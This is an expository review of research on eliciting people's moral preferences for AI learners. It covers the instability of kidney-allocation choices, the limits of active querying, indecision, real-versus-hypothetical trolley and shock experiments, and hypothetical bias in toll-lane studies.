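Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make choices like this one:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterward | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Someone might hold that a kidney should go to the patient whose life it would extend most, and also that nobody should receive one before a patient who has waited longer. Neither choice satisfies both norms, so this is a dilemma. Answers split almost evenly, with 52.9% favoring patient A.

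Some comparisons are easier. In one, both patients would gain 25 years of life. The first has three elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work 10 hours a week, while the second has no dependents, has waited one year and could work 30. This is a dilemma only for someone who thinks working hours should count, and most people give them little or no weight.

### The same questions for two weeks

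For the larger of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people online and offered them ten sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats. They analyzed data from the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

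Three of the six comparisons had an obvious answer, and people gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. The other three divided people, who gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six. A smaller study, which analyzed 19 people, had one comparison that divided them, and they gave their usual answer to it 90% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the instability at 10% to 18%, although the averages in their tables range from 10% to 14%.

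These figures make people look steadier than they are. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would average about 59%. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A survey that asks each question once can't detect this inconsistency.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. For the comparison in the table, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an unusual answer and 9.1 seconds to give a usual one. The number of differences between patients doesn't explain the instability alone, since one of the obvious comparisons also differed on all five features. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and people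 were less consistent when choosing between patients whose total scores were similar under those weights.

This complicates active querying, because the questions that reveal most about someone's weights are often close calls, which people answer least reliably.

### A change of mind halfway through

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated people to test when active querying still beats random questions. Most of the simulated people scored each option by a weighted sum of its features. Each answered up to 50 questions, and a program then predicted 1,000 further answers. One version of the program always asked about the pair of options it predicted to be closest to a tie, and another chose the question with the highest information gain. Both beat random questions when the simulated people had fixed weights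 and made no mistakes.

The researchers then had people change their weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some dropped all but one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the information-gain version recovered well. Even after a complete switch, it outperformed random questions again within 20 questions on average. With ten features and a change at question 20 or 30, both versions did no better than random questions for the rest of the run, and sometimes worse. Smaller changes, such as keeping only the four most important features, reduced performance much less.

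Early answers can mislead the program because they determine what it asks next. Suppose someone at first treats a year on the waiting list as worth four years of life gained. By halving the range of possible weights five times, a program can narrow the figure to between about 3.6 and 4.3. The person then decides that a year of waiting is worth only half a year of life. The program keeps asking about trade-offs of around four to one, and the person now always chooses the patient who would gain more life. If the program treats every answer as correct, it will settle on 3.6, the lowest value remaining. A program that allows for mistakes will eventually leave that range, but only after many surprising answers. A random question might compare one year of waiting with one year of life, and the answer would reveal the change at once.

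### Rules that a weighted sum can't express

Active querying also needs a formula that can represent how the person decides. Keswani and colleagues tested what happens without one by simulating people who didn't decide by weighted sums, while the program still fitted weighted sums. Some simulated people followed a short series of if-then rules. For them, active querying did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and with many features the information-gain version was only marginally better after 30 questions. Other simulated people let one feature change the importance of another, or used features that weren't available to the program. Active querying kept its advantage when there were few such complications relative to the number of features, but lost most of it as their number grew.

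People do reason in these ways. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public as they made three such choices, including the one in the table. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One person cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis grows, or that dependents mattered only if they were young.

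Interview participants also used both of the main ways to formalize priorities. One looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close, which is a strict ordering with coarse steps, much like the one Halder and colleagues use for driving rules. Another gave each patient points for every advantage, with more points for some advantages than others, which is a weighted sum. Many participants said assigning weights best described what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. A program that assumes the same formula for everyone will therefore get some people's priorities wrong.

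One remedy is to also learn how each person transforms the features before comparing the patients. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a model that estimates these transformations, using data from 55 participants and from simulated people based on the interviews.

### Hesitation and shifting weights

The third assumption is that answers contain little noise, and here the kind of noise matters more than the amount. A person with fixed weights may hesitate when two patients seem nearly equal. Alternatively, the weights themselves may vary from one question to the next. If w is the list of weights and x lists the differences between patients A and B, the person chooses A when

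w · x + ε > 0 (hesitation), or

(w + η) · x > 0 (shifting weights),

where ε and η are random and drawn afresh for each question.

Suppose A is ahead by 1 point and the noise typically moves the result by 1 point (its standard deviation). Either kind of person will choose B about 16% of the time. If every difference between the patients doubles, the person who hesitates sees a lead of 2 points with the same noise, and chooses B only 2% of the time. For the person with shifting weights, the noise doubles too, so they still choose B 16% of the time.

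A program can therefore deal with hesitation by asking about patients who differ more clearly, and all the answers will still reflect the same weights. This doesn't help when the weights themselves shift, because each answer reflects weights that may have changed by the next question. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, hesitation lowered accuracy, but the information-gain version of active querying still beat random questions even when hesitation was high. When the weights shifted, neither version of active querying did better than random questions at nearly all noise levels.

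It is hard to tell whether real people's weights shift between sessions or stay fixed while hesitation makes their answers vary. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that models from two of a person's sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons in the larger study. Models fitted to sessions simulated with a perfectly consistent rule agreed on 88.6%, and the researchers conclude that people change how they decide from session to session. But fixed weights combined with hesitation would also lower agreement below 88.6%. People's steady answers to the obvious comparisons don't rule out shifting weights, because one patient in those comparisons was better on nearly everything people care about, and shifting weights would seldom reverse such a choice.

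Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of comparisons, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the comparison is unfair. The models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, which gave them up to ten times as many answers and makes them less erratic.

A better test would compare questions repeated within a session with questions repeated on different days. If people's weights shift from day to day, their answers should agree more often within a session than across days. If they are only hesitating, the time between repeats shouldn't matter.

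Some people also change their minds for a reason. In the kidney interviews, 4 of the 20 participants revised their opinion about whether a feature mattered while explaining it. One first said that working hours should be irrelevant, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. A learner should probably prefer the later opinion, but a program that averages the answers will treat the change as noise.

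### When people can't decide

Most of these studies forced people to choose a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let 62 people answer "flip a coin" instead, and required another 60 to choose a patient. Over 15 questions, the first group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient in each pair, 74 for the less popular one and 275 for the coin. The second group voted 751 to 149 for the more popular patient.

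People can vote to toss a coin even when they lean toward one patient. If we discard the coin votes, the more popular patients get 89% of the first group's votes, compared with 83% in the second group. If we count each coin vote as half a vote for each patient, they get 77%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both interpretations statistically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted to toss a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, so many of them must have had a preference but been unwilling to decide.

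People may be reluctant to decide because the patients seem equal, because both or neither seem deserving, or because each has a strong claim of a different kind. In the comparison from the table, one interview participant chose the patient with a dependent but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* reanalyzes the interview transcripts and finds signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or hedging, in 18 of the 20 participants. Eight showed such signs in at least two of their three choices.

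The same paper simulates what happens when a program doesn't allow for this. Some simulated people resolved their indecision by tossing a coin, some by following their top priority and some by favoring whoever was most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. On average, decisions based on those weights were nearly as good as the best ones, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39% of the most that could be at stake in a choice.

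An "undecided" button made learning faster and more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A program that got only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its model of how the simulated people answered was exactly right. A program that discarded the undecided answers had an even larger error of 0.34. Real people might also press the button to save effort, which the simulations don't include.

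Language models are a poor substitute for people here. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin toss.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

Active querying may still work for moral questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used it with 26 people from academic communities. Participants compared the results of two whole transplant systems instead of two patients. One system might save more people on the waiting list, for example, but give fewer hearts to patients from poor areas. Participants could also answer that a pair was too close to call.

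The program needed about 40 questions per person (range 17 to 74). Each participant then answered ten random questions as a check. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those too close to call. Most of the errors were near ties. Accuracy without the close calls rose to 93.6% when the researchers also accepted predictions that missed by no more than 0.1, on a scale where each outcome runs from 0 to 1.

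A weighted sum also did better here than the interviews might suggest. For the 13 people who explained some of their answers in writing, it predicted 82.3% of the check answers. Language models that also received the explanations predicted at most 79.2%.

Asking people about whole systems can also reveal priorities that don't show up when they choose between two patients. Someone may want poor and rich patients to receive a fair share of organs overall, without thinking that the poorer patient should be chosen in any particular comparison. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* proves that no number of individual choices can reveal how much weight a person gives to some priorities of this kind.

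The result has limits. Zilberstein and colleagues left out people who gave up partway, typically after about eight questions, and these people may have been the least certain. The check also came right after the other questions, so it can't show whether people would have given the same answers a week later.

### Repeats, random questions and old answers

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions at different times when the stakes are high. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and the answers are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repeats can also reveal a change of mind, which shows up as a run of one answer followed by a run of the other. In that case, the program should ask the person which answer they stand by instead of averaging.

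Random questions are inefficient for learning weights, but mixing some in can show that the program has been asking about the wrong trade-offs. They also give a fair test of the result, as in the heart study, because the program didn't choose them based on its current estimates.

Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the first few answers or giving old answers less weight. This should help if people's priorities settle after some practice, as the simulated people's priorities did after their one change. But it wastes good answers from someone whose priorities were stable all along.

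### From kidneys to roads and kitchens

The simulations should apply to driving as much as to medicine, because nothing in them is specific to kidney allocation. A program that asks a driver how long a delay must be to justify crossing a solid line will have the same trouble if the driver changes their mind after 20 questions, or cares about delay only once it exceeds a minute. The answers are also likely to be least reliable where two violations seem about equally bad.

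The percentages from the kidney studies may not carry over to driving. The participants were mostly members of the public with no stake in the outcome, facing a kind of decision few of them would ever have made. Drivers deal with lines, gaps and delays every day, so their answers may be steadier, or they may have habits they have never put into words. Boerstler and colleagues warn that people's answers about self-driving cars might be more or less stable than their answers about kidneys. Nobody in these studies allocated a real kidney, so even a perfectly stable answer might not match what the person would do.

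Close calls also matter less in many everyday conflicts than in kidney allocation. Even when someone can't choose between two patients, the decision about who gets the kidney matters greatly to both of them. If a driver can't say whether to wait 20 seconds behind a truck or cross the line on an empty road, either choice will probably do, and a rulebook can leave the two options unranked. The same is true for a household robot that could report a small leak now or after a phone call. It makes sense to save the repeated questions for conflicts in which somebody could get hurt.

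## Posed dilemmas against real electric shocks

A learner that relies on posed dilemmas, whether about kidneys or cars, needs some evidence that people's answers predict what they do in a real conflict. Researchers can't stage car crashes to test this, so the psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues at Ghent University in Belgium have had people decide who should get an electric shock.

### Five mice or one

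For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) first had 208 students complete an online questionnaire with ten dilemmas like the runaway trolley problem, where someone can sacrifice one person to save several. The students rated how appropriate each sacrifice would be from 1 to 5 and filled in personality scales for traits such as empathy, psychopathy and the enjoyment of hard thinking.

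One to two weeks later, students came to the laboratory one at a time and found an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterward. Fifteen students never came and one withdrew on seeing the cages, which left 192.

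Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 66% said they would, compared with 84% of participants who actually pressed it in the laboratory. Given the sample sizes, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percentage points. Bostyn and colleagues note that some virtual-reality studies had found a shift in the same direction.

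They also tested whether a student's ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted the choice about the mice. They used an odds ratio, which is 1 if the ratings made no difference and above 1 if students who approved more of sacrifice were more likely to press. It was 2.14 for the students who only imagined the mice and 1.35 for those who faced them, and the second result's difference from 1 could easily be chance. None of the personality scales predicted the real choice either.

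The questionnaire ratings gave little idea of whether a student would press the button, but they did predict how quickly students pressed it and how they felt about their decision. Among the students who pressed the button, those who approved more of sacrifice pressed it sooner. Students who approved more of sacrifice also reported less doubt about their decision and less discomfort in making it.

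### Predicting a group and predicting a person

Predicting how many people in a group will press a button is different from predicting which of them will. Suppose that 100 students had done both versions of the mouse dilemma, and that 66 said they would press and 84 did. Two very different results would fit those totals:

| | Pressed, of the 66 who said yes | Pressed, of the 34 who said no | Total |
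|---|---|---|---|
| Answers reveal something about each person | 66 | 18 | 84 |
| Answers reveal nothing about each person | 55 | 29 | 84 |

In the top row, a survey would underestimate the share of the group that pressed by 18 points, but people's answers would still help predict who pressed, because everyone who said yes did and only about half of the others did. In the bottom row, about 84% of both groups pressed, so a student's answer didn't help predict whether that student would press.

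The mouse experiment can't distinguish these cases, because no student answered the question about the mice and then faced the real choice. It tests group prediction by comparing different people on the same dilemma, and individual prediction by comparing the same people on different dilemmas. The second test has an obvious weakness, because a student could refuse to kill one person to save five others and still be willing to shock a mouse, without inconsistency.

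Bostyn and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that the ratings did predict answers to the imaginary mouse dilemma, and that students' empathy for animals made no difference to what they chose. This helps, but the students in the imaginary version answered one written dilemma after another. Some may have tried to stay consistent, which would have been harder for students who had filled in the questionnaire a week or two before.

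### What the critics said

Four groups of researchers published commentaries on the experiment, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered them together in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*

Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that the two odds ratios don't necessarily differ just because only one was significant. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. The real group's odds ratio was too imprecise to distinguish the two. A rough calculation from the published figures puts it between 0.7 and 2.7, a range that easily includes the other group's 2.14.

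Bostyn and Roets concede that they had too few students to compare the groups, but they maintain that the real group was large enough by itself to give a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imaginary version. Their own results suggest that the chance was only about 56%. The odds ratio in the real group was 1.35, and dividing its logarithm, 0.30, by the reported test statistic, 0.83, gives a standard error of 0.36. The odds ratio in the imaginary version was 2.14. Its logarithm, 0.76, is 2.1 standard errors, just above the 1.96 needed for significance, so the test would miss a true effect of that size almost half the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way about whether answers predict acts.

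Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, instead used the difference between students' ratings of how appropriate it would be to make the sacrifice and how appropriate it would be not to. This difference was weakly associated with the real choice, on the edge of significance. Bostyn and Roets object that subtracting the ratings discards information, since a student who approves of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. They add that even if there is a small association, the answers would have little predictive value.

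Plunkett and Greene argue more broadly that psychologists use trolley dilemmas less to sort people than to find out, for example, why most people accept diverting a trolley toward one person but not pushing that person in front of it. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) similarly argue that few people will ever have to make such a choice but everyone judges those who do, and that answers to posed dilemmas can show how. Bostyn and Roets largely agree. The point is useful for self-driving cars because most people will judge the car's decisions rather than make them as the driver.

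A single yes-or-no choice is also a poor measure of a person. Suppose half the students would press the button 94% of the time if they faced the mice repeatedly, and the other half 74% of the time. On average 84% would press, as in the experiment. The best prediction for either kind of student would be "press", so knowing which kind a student was would not make the prediction more accurate. Detecting this fairly large difference would take many choices from each student, or a great many students.

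### Lost meals in Uganda

The fourth commentary came from Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. They had run real dilemmas several years before the mouse experiment, with children in a Ugandan orphanage who stood to lose meals. In an experiment they published in 2014, a participant could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five others. The losses were real, and the gap between words and acts ran the opposite way:

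| | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

The survey errors ran in opposite directions, so a designer could not measure the error in one experiment and use it to correct the other. Adding that correction of 18 points to the Chinese answers gives 91%, when only 49% acted, and adding it to the British answers gives an impossible 109%. Most of the Chinese participants also said they would act, when just under half did.

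Bostyn and Roets think the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. The children would not have had the extra meals without the experiment, so a participant withdrew a benefit instead of inflicting pain. The loss also came weeks later and on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room. Colman and colleagues suspect the difference between mice and people may matter. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences matter.

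Colman and colleagues also object that the Ghent researchers compared judgments with actions. The ten dilemmas asked whether a sacrifice was appropriate, while the laboratory experiment recorded whether the student pressed the button. People don't always do what they think is permissible, and they sometimes do what they think is wrong. In a 2015 experiment with the same orphanage, the three researchers compared clicking the switch with dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, which stands in for pushing someone off the footbridge. More participants thought it permissible to click than to drag, but there was no significant difference in how many did each. Still, participants' judgments were related to what they did, so the researchers think judgments probably have some predictive power.

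Their last complaint is about deception. Students who have heard of earlier fake-shock experiments may suspect another, and on average the Ghent students were 55% sure afterward that no shock would have come. Only 12 were completely sure, and Bostyn and colleagues got the same results after excluding them. Doubt shouldn't change the choice of a student who simply counts victims, because it reduces the expected harm to five mice and to one mouse by the same proportion. But a student who objects to causing pain may find it easier to press a button that probably does nothing. That could explain some of the gap between 66% and 84%, although the researchers found no sign that suspicion affected their results.

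### One person or two

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) had 794 participants across two studies decide who would get a real electric shock. Three people working with the researchers sat on chairs with electrodes attached to their wrists. Two of them would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered posed dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about a general deciding whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten.

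The first study varied distance. Some participants could redirect the shock from afar, while others had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. The second study varied whether the people in the chairs were men or women. Neither distance nor gender significantly affected what participants chose. The distance result is surprising because people who answer posed dilemmas usually object much more to pushing someone than to throwing a switch, but it fits the 2015 experiment with the photographs.

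This time the earlier answers did predict the choice. The 2025 paper describes the prediction as moderate, and Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his article for general readers. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate. If half of a group redirected the shock and half of the group had said they favored such sacrifices, a correlation of 0.3 would let a program use the earlier answers to guess people's choices correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be correct 60% of the time. Either level of accuracy would be useful to a researcher, but too low for a robot that has to get its owner's priorities right.

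These are better tests of individual prediction than the mouse experiment, because the sample is about four times as large and the harm falls on people in both the questions and the laboratory. But the questions are about bombs and trolleys, while the laboratory choice is about a brief shock. Someone who refuses to let a general bomb a kindergarten may reasonably give one person a shock to spare two others. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from asking about a different dilemma, rather than from a difference between what people say and what they do.

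### The second shock

The participants then watched the shock being delivered, and the experimenter gave them the same choice again, with the same three people. In the distance study, which *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) first reported separately, 35% of the 438 participants switched. Across both studies, about a third did. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the harm. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

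Bostyn writes that a participant's first choice did not predict the second. About two thirds of participants chose the same way twice, but that much agreement can arise by chance. If 77% of people redirect the shock each time and the two choices are unrelated, 65% will repeat their choice (0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65).

Switching is a problem for any fixed ranking of the dilemma's two apparent norms, which are to harm as few people as possible and not to cause harm yourself. Let a be the weight of one person's shock and b the weight of causing a shock. Leaving the machine alone has a penalty of 2a, and redirecting the shock has a penalty of a + b. A person should redirect if b is less than a, and leave the machine alone if b is more than a. This calculation is the same for the first and second choices, so no fixed pair of weights can make a person switch. A strict ordering can't either, because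 the norm ranked first decides both choices.

A third norm can explain it. Suppose there is a penalty c for each person who gets a second shock while somebody else has had none. With a and c both set to 1, the penalties for two people who differ only in b are:

| | First choice: leave | First choice: redirect | Second choice: leave | Second choice: redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
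| b = 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The person in the top row redirects the first shock but leaves the second alone, because the single volunteer has already had a turn. The person in the bottom row does the reverse. Both switch their choice without changing their priorities.

A learner whose list contains only the first two norms would see a choice that implies b is less than a, then one that implies the opposite. It would probably conclude, wrongly, that the two weights are about equal or that the person is careless. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help. In a person's choices, a missing norm looks the same as weights that shift from one question to the next, a possibility the kidney studies raised.

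The new norm also depends on what happened earlier, so a learner has to track who has already suffered. Kasenberg and Scheutz's automata could do this. Posed dilemmas seldom include that history, and Moral Machine visitors judge each crash in isolation. But a fleet of cars with one set of priorities resolves the same conflict the same way thousands of times, and the harm may keep falling on the same kind of person, such as the cyclist. Many of the Ghent participants avoided this kind of repetition after a single round.

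When the researchers asked, some participants gave reasons that didn't fit this scheme. Some thought a shock is easier to bear in company, so two people suffering together were not twice as badly off as one suffering alone. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Two participants who left the machine alone might therefore have had quite different priorities, and a record of their choices would not distinguish them.

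### Lost bonuses and answers from years before

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, a discussion paper from the economics network IZA, used money instead of pain. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas in a study four to five years earlier. In his Payoff-Trolley game, bags of money replaced the people on the tracks, and each bag was another participant's $1 bonus. The player could do nothing and let the trolley destroy the bags on the main track, or pull a lever and destroy those on the sidetrack.

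Each person played 15 scenarios, with 0, 1, 3 or 5 bags on each track. Dickinson then picked one scenario at random to count for real, and a randomly chosen player's choice determined which of the others lost their bonuses. That player's own dollar was not at risk, so selfishness didn't affect the choice.

He classed people as utilitarian if they destroyed the smaller number of bonuses in all 12 scenarios where the numbers differed. Those whose old answers had been utilitarian in the same sense were 13 percentage points more likely to be classed this way, after allowing for age, sex and several other traits. Such a link with answers so old suggests that people's responses to dilemmas are partly stable, despite the noise found in the kidney studies.

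However, only three of the 15 scenarios set the norm of saving more bonuses against the norm of not causing a loss. These have 3 bags against 1, 5 against 1 and 5 against 3, with the larger number on the main track. The other scenarios are not dilemmas. For example, with five bags on one track and none on the other, the player can save everyone. With one bag on the main track and three on the sidetrack, doing nothing satisfies both norms. When Dickinson considered only the six scenarios with unequal numbers and at least one bag on each track, the advantage of knowing someone's old answers fell to 7 points, which was barely significant even by the more lenient test he had planned.

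Some of the link may therefore reflect how carefully people read the task rather than how they rank norms. Pulling a lever to destroy five bonuses instead of three looks more like a mistake than a moral position. People who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were more often utilitarian and less often destroyed bonuses needlessly. Dickinson controlled for these scores when estimating the 13 points, but a six-question test can't capture all the differences in how careful people are.

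He also tested whether people who had failed to pull the lever when it would have saved more lives would fail again when it would save more bonuses. They were 18 percentage points more likely to, but only about 14 of the 301 participants failed to pull it in the bonus task, which is too few to show much.

The Payoff-Trolley game tests whether people's survey answers predict their own actions, since the same people answered and acted. It is a poor test of predictions about groups, because a survey about deaths and a game about dollars might give different averages even if everyone were consistent. Even for individuals, the survey answers seldom change the best prediction. About 87% of participants always destroyed the smaller number of bonuses in those six scenarios. If the figure was, say, 89% for people with utilitarian answers and 82% for the rest, the best prediction for anyone in either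 group would still be that they will save as many bonuses as they can.

### Which prediction a designer needs

A company that writes one rulebook for every car it sells needs to predict how many drivers would cross a solid line and in what circumstances, but not which drivers would. If it only wanted to know which of two norms most people put first, it could have relied on the survey about the mice, since a majority chose to press in both versions, but the Chinese answers about the meals would have misled it.

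Learning weights takes more accurate data than learning which option the majority chooses. In logistic regression, the gap between the two options is ln(66/34) = 0.66 for the imaginary mice and ln(84/16) = 1.66 for the real ones. If the goal is to reproduce what people do, a learner that used the survey would underestimate the preference for the five mice by a factor of 2.5. That error could reverse its decision in a new scene with a stronger reason on the other side.

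A household robot that learns from its owner's answers has to predict what that individual will do, and so does a car that adapts to its driver. Active querying usually aims at this kind of prediction, but the evidence for it is weaker. A robot could ask 40 excellent questions, learn exactly how its owner answers dilemmas, and still be wrong about what the owner would do. The tests in earlier sections couldn't detect this because they checked the learned weights against more answers of the same kind.

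It isn't obvious that the robot should copy what its owner would do. A person who tailgates may sincerely believe that nobody should, and would not want a car to learn the habit. The mouse experiment offers some support for trusting people's answers. Students' ratings didn't clearly predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how comfortable they were with their decision. If a designer wants a machine whose choices people can accept afterward, the ratings may be a better guide than the act, which the students performed once, under stress, with 20 seconds to decide. Only the acts matter, though, for a car that has to anticipate what other drivers will do.

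More detailed questions might narrow the gap. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared real and hypothetical choices between money and sparing someone else a shock. People were more willing to harm others for money than they had said, but adding detail about the situation to the hypothetical version moved their answers step by step toward what people really did. So a question about the parked truck could include the driver's view of the street, how late the driver is and who is waiting behind.

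Answers to familiar dilemmas may also transfer better to real behavior. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) suggest in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* that strange scenarios may trigger unusual ways of thinking, and that people's ordinary habits of judgment may work badly on them. Ordinary driving is far more familiar than diverting a shock, and researchers can compare drivers' answers with what they do on the road. A household robot could run a small test of its own by asking whether its owner would want it to interrupt a phone call to report a minor leak, then watching whether the owner interrupts the next time they find a leak while someone else is on the phone.

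## Toll lanes: what drivers say and what they pay

Transport economists face a similar problem when they try to learn from real trips how much drivers would pay to save an hour. On most roads nobody can buy time, and on toll roads the price tends to rise just as traffic gets worse. Someone who pays $4 at rush hour may care about speed, or about not being late, or may hardly notice $4. Economists therefore also ask people to choose between invented trips in which tolls and travel times vary independently, and for more than thirty years they have compared drivers' answers with what drivers do on the road.

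These trade-offs are between goods, not norms. Nobody does wrong by spending $3 or arriving ten minutes later, so the results can't show whether a driver treats a norm as absolute. The comparison is still useful because the hypothetical and real choices concern the same road and use the same units, so researchers can measure the gap between them and try to correct for it.

### The express lanes on State Route 91

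On a ten-mile stretch of California's State Route 91, near Los Angeles, drivers can use the ordinary lanes for free or pay to use express lanes. Small, Winston and Yan (2005), in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, studied how morning drivers chose between them. The toll varied by hour on a preset schedule. Students with stopwatches repeatedly timed the trip in the free lanes, while the express lanes always took about 8 minutes.

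*Valuing time and reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2005) reviews the studies of this road and of a similar one near San Diego. Both roads suit such studies because drivers had few other routes and little public transport, so they were mostly just choosing a lane. On State Route 91, speed and reliability also vary differently over the morning. An early accident can disrupt traffic for hours, so unexpected delays peak later than ordinary congestion does.

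Small and colleagues had real choices from 522 people, about a quarter of whom took the express lanes. They also had 633 answers to posed choices from 81 people, 55 of whom were among the 522. Small and colleagues give this example of a posed choice in a supplement to the paper:

| | Free lanes | Express lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual travel time | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Toll | None | $3.75 |
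| Unexpected delays of 10 minutes or more | 1 day in 5 | 1 day in 20 |

The real choices implied that the median driver valued an hour saved at $21.46 (90% confidence interval $11.47 to $29.32), close to the average hourly wage. The posed choices implied $11.92 ($7.09 to $21.06), or 56% as much. Both estimates are imprecise, but a study of the San Diego road found a gap in the same direction. Brownstone and Small report that this study, by Arindam Ghosh, found $40 for real choices and $16 for posed ones, mostly from the same people in the same telephone interview.

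A gap of this size can reverse a prediction. In the example above, the ten minutes saved are worth $3.58 at the real value of time and $1.99 at the posed value. The drop in unexpected delays adds $0.81, according to the posed answers. The express lanes are therefore worth $4.39 or $2.80 to the median driver, depending on which value of time we use, and the toll is $3.75. (This ignores any general liking for one set of lanes.)

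The survey answers were better at telling drivers apart. Small and colleagues found a strong correlation between a person's hypothetical and real choices, so people who favored the express lanes in the survey also tended to pay for them. This result is more encouraging than those of the electric-shock experiments, perhaps because the survey asked commuters about a choice they already faced.

### Explanations for the gap

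Brownstone and Small suggest that drivers may misjudge time. When researchers asked drivers how much time the express lanes would save, they typically named about twice the true figure. A driver who remembers a 10-minute delay as 20 minutes will react to a survey question about 20 minutes as they would to 10 minutes on the road, so the value of time estimated from the survey will be half the real one. Brownstone and Small also suggest that people may plan to take the free lanes but leave home late and have to pay, whereas survey respondents aren't running late for the trip they are asked about.

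Krčál, Staněk and colleagues (2019), in *Real consequences matters*, designed an experiment in which neither explanation could apply. More than 300 Czech students each made 80 choices between going home after an evening session and staying up to 90 minutes longer for money. For some students the choices were hypothetical. For the others, the researchers picked one of the 80 at random and carried it out. Both groups answered the same questions, but the value of time implied by the hypothetical choices was 71% of the value implied by the real ones.

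Most of that gap came from students who had plans for the evening. They seem to have considered those plans mainly when they might really have to change them. The gap was smaller among students with plans who did well on a test of mental speed, and paying people a fixed sum to think carefully didn't reduce it. Drivers on State Route 91 may still misjudge time, but this result shows that a gap can arise without such errors. A survey about the parked truck could go wrong in the same way if drivers say they would wait without thinking about the meeting they would miss.

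Drivers may also answer strategically. Someone who opposes tolls has a reason to reject every toll they are asked about, however much time it would save, in the hope of influencing policy.

### How common the gap is

Economists call the gap between stated and actual choices hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the studies that tested for it by comparing survey choices with more realistic ones. In health, 7 of 10 studies found little or no bias, while 11 of 18 on consumer goods found strong evidence of it. In transport, 12 of 14 found a significant bias, and neither of the exceptions involved money.

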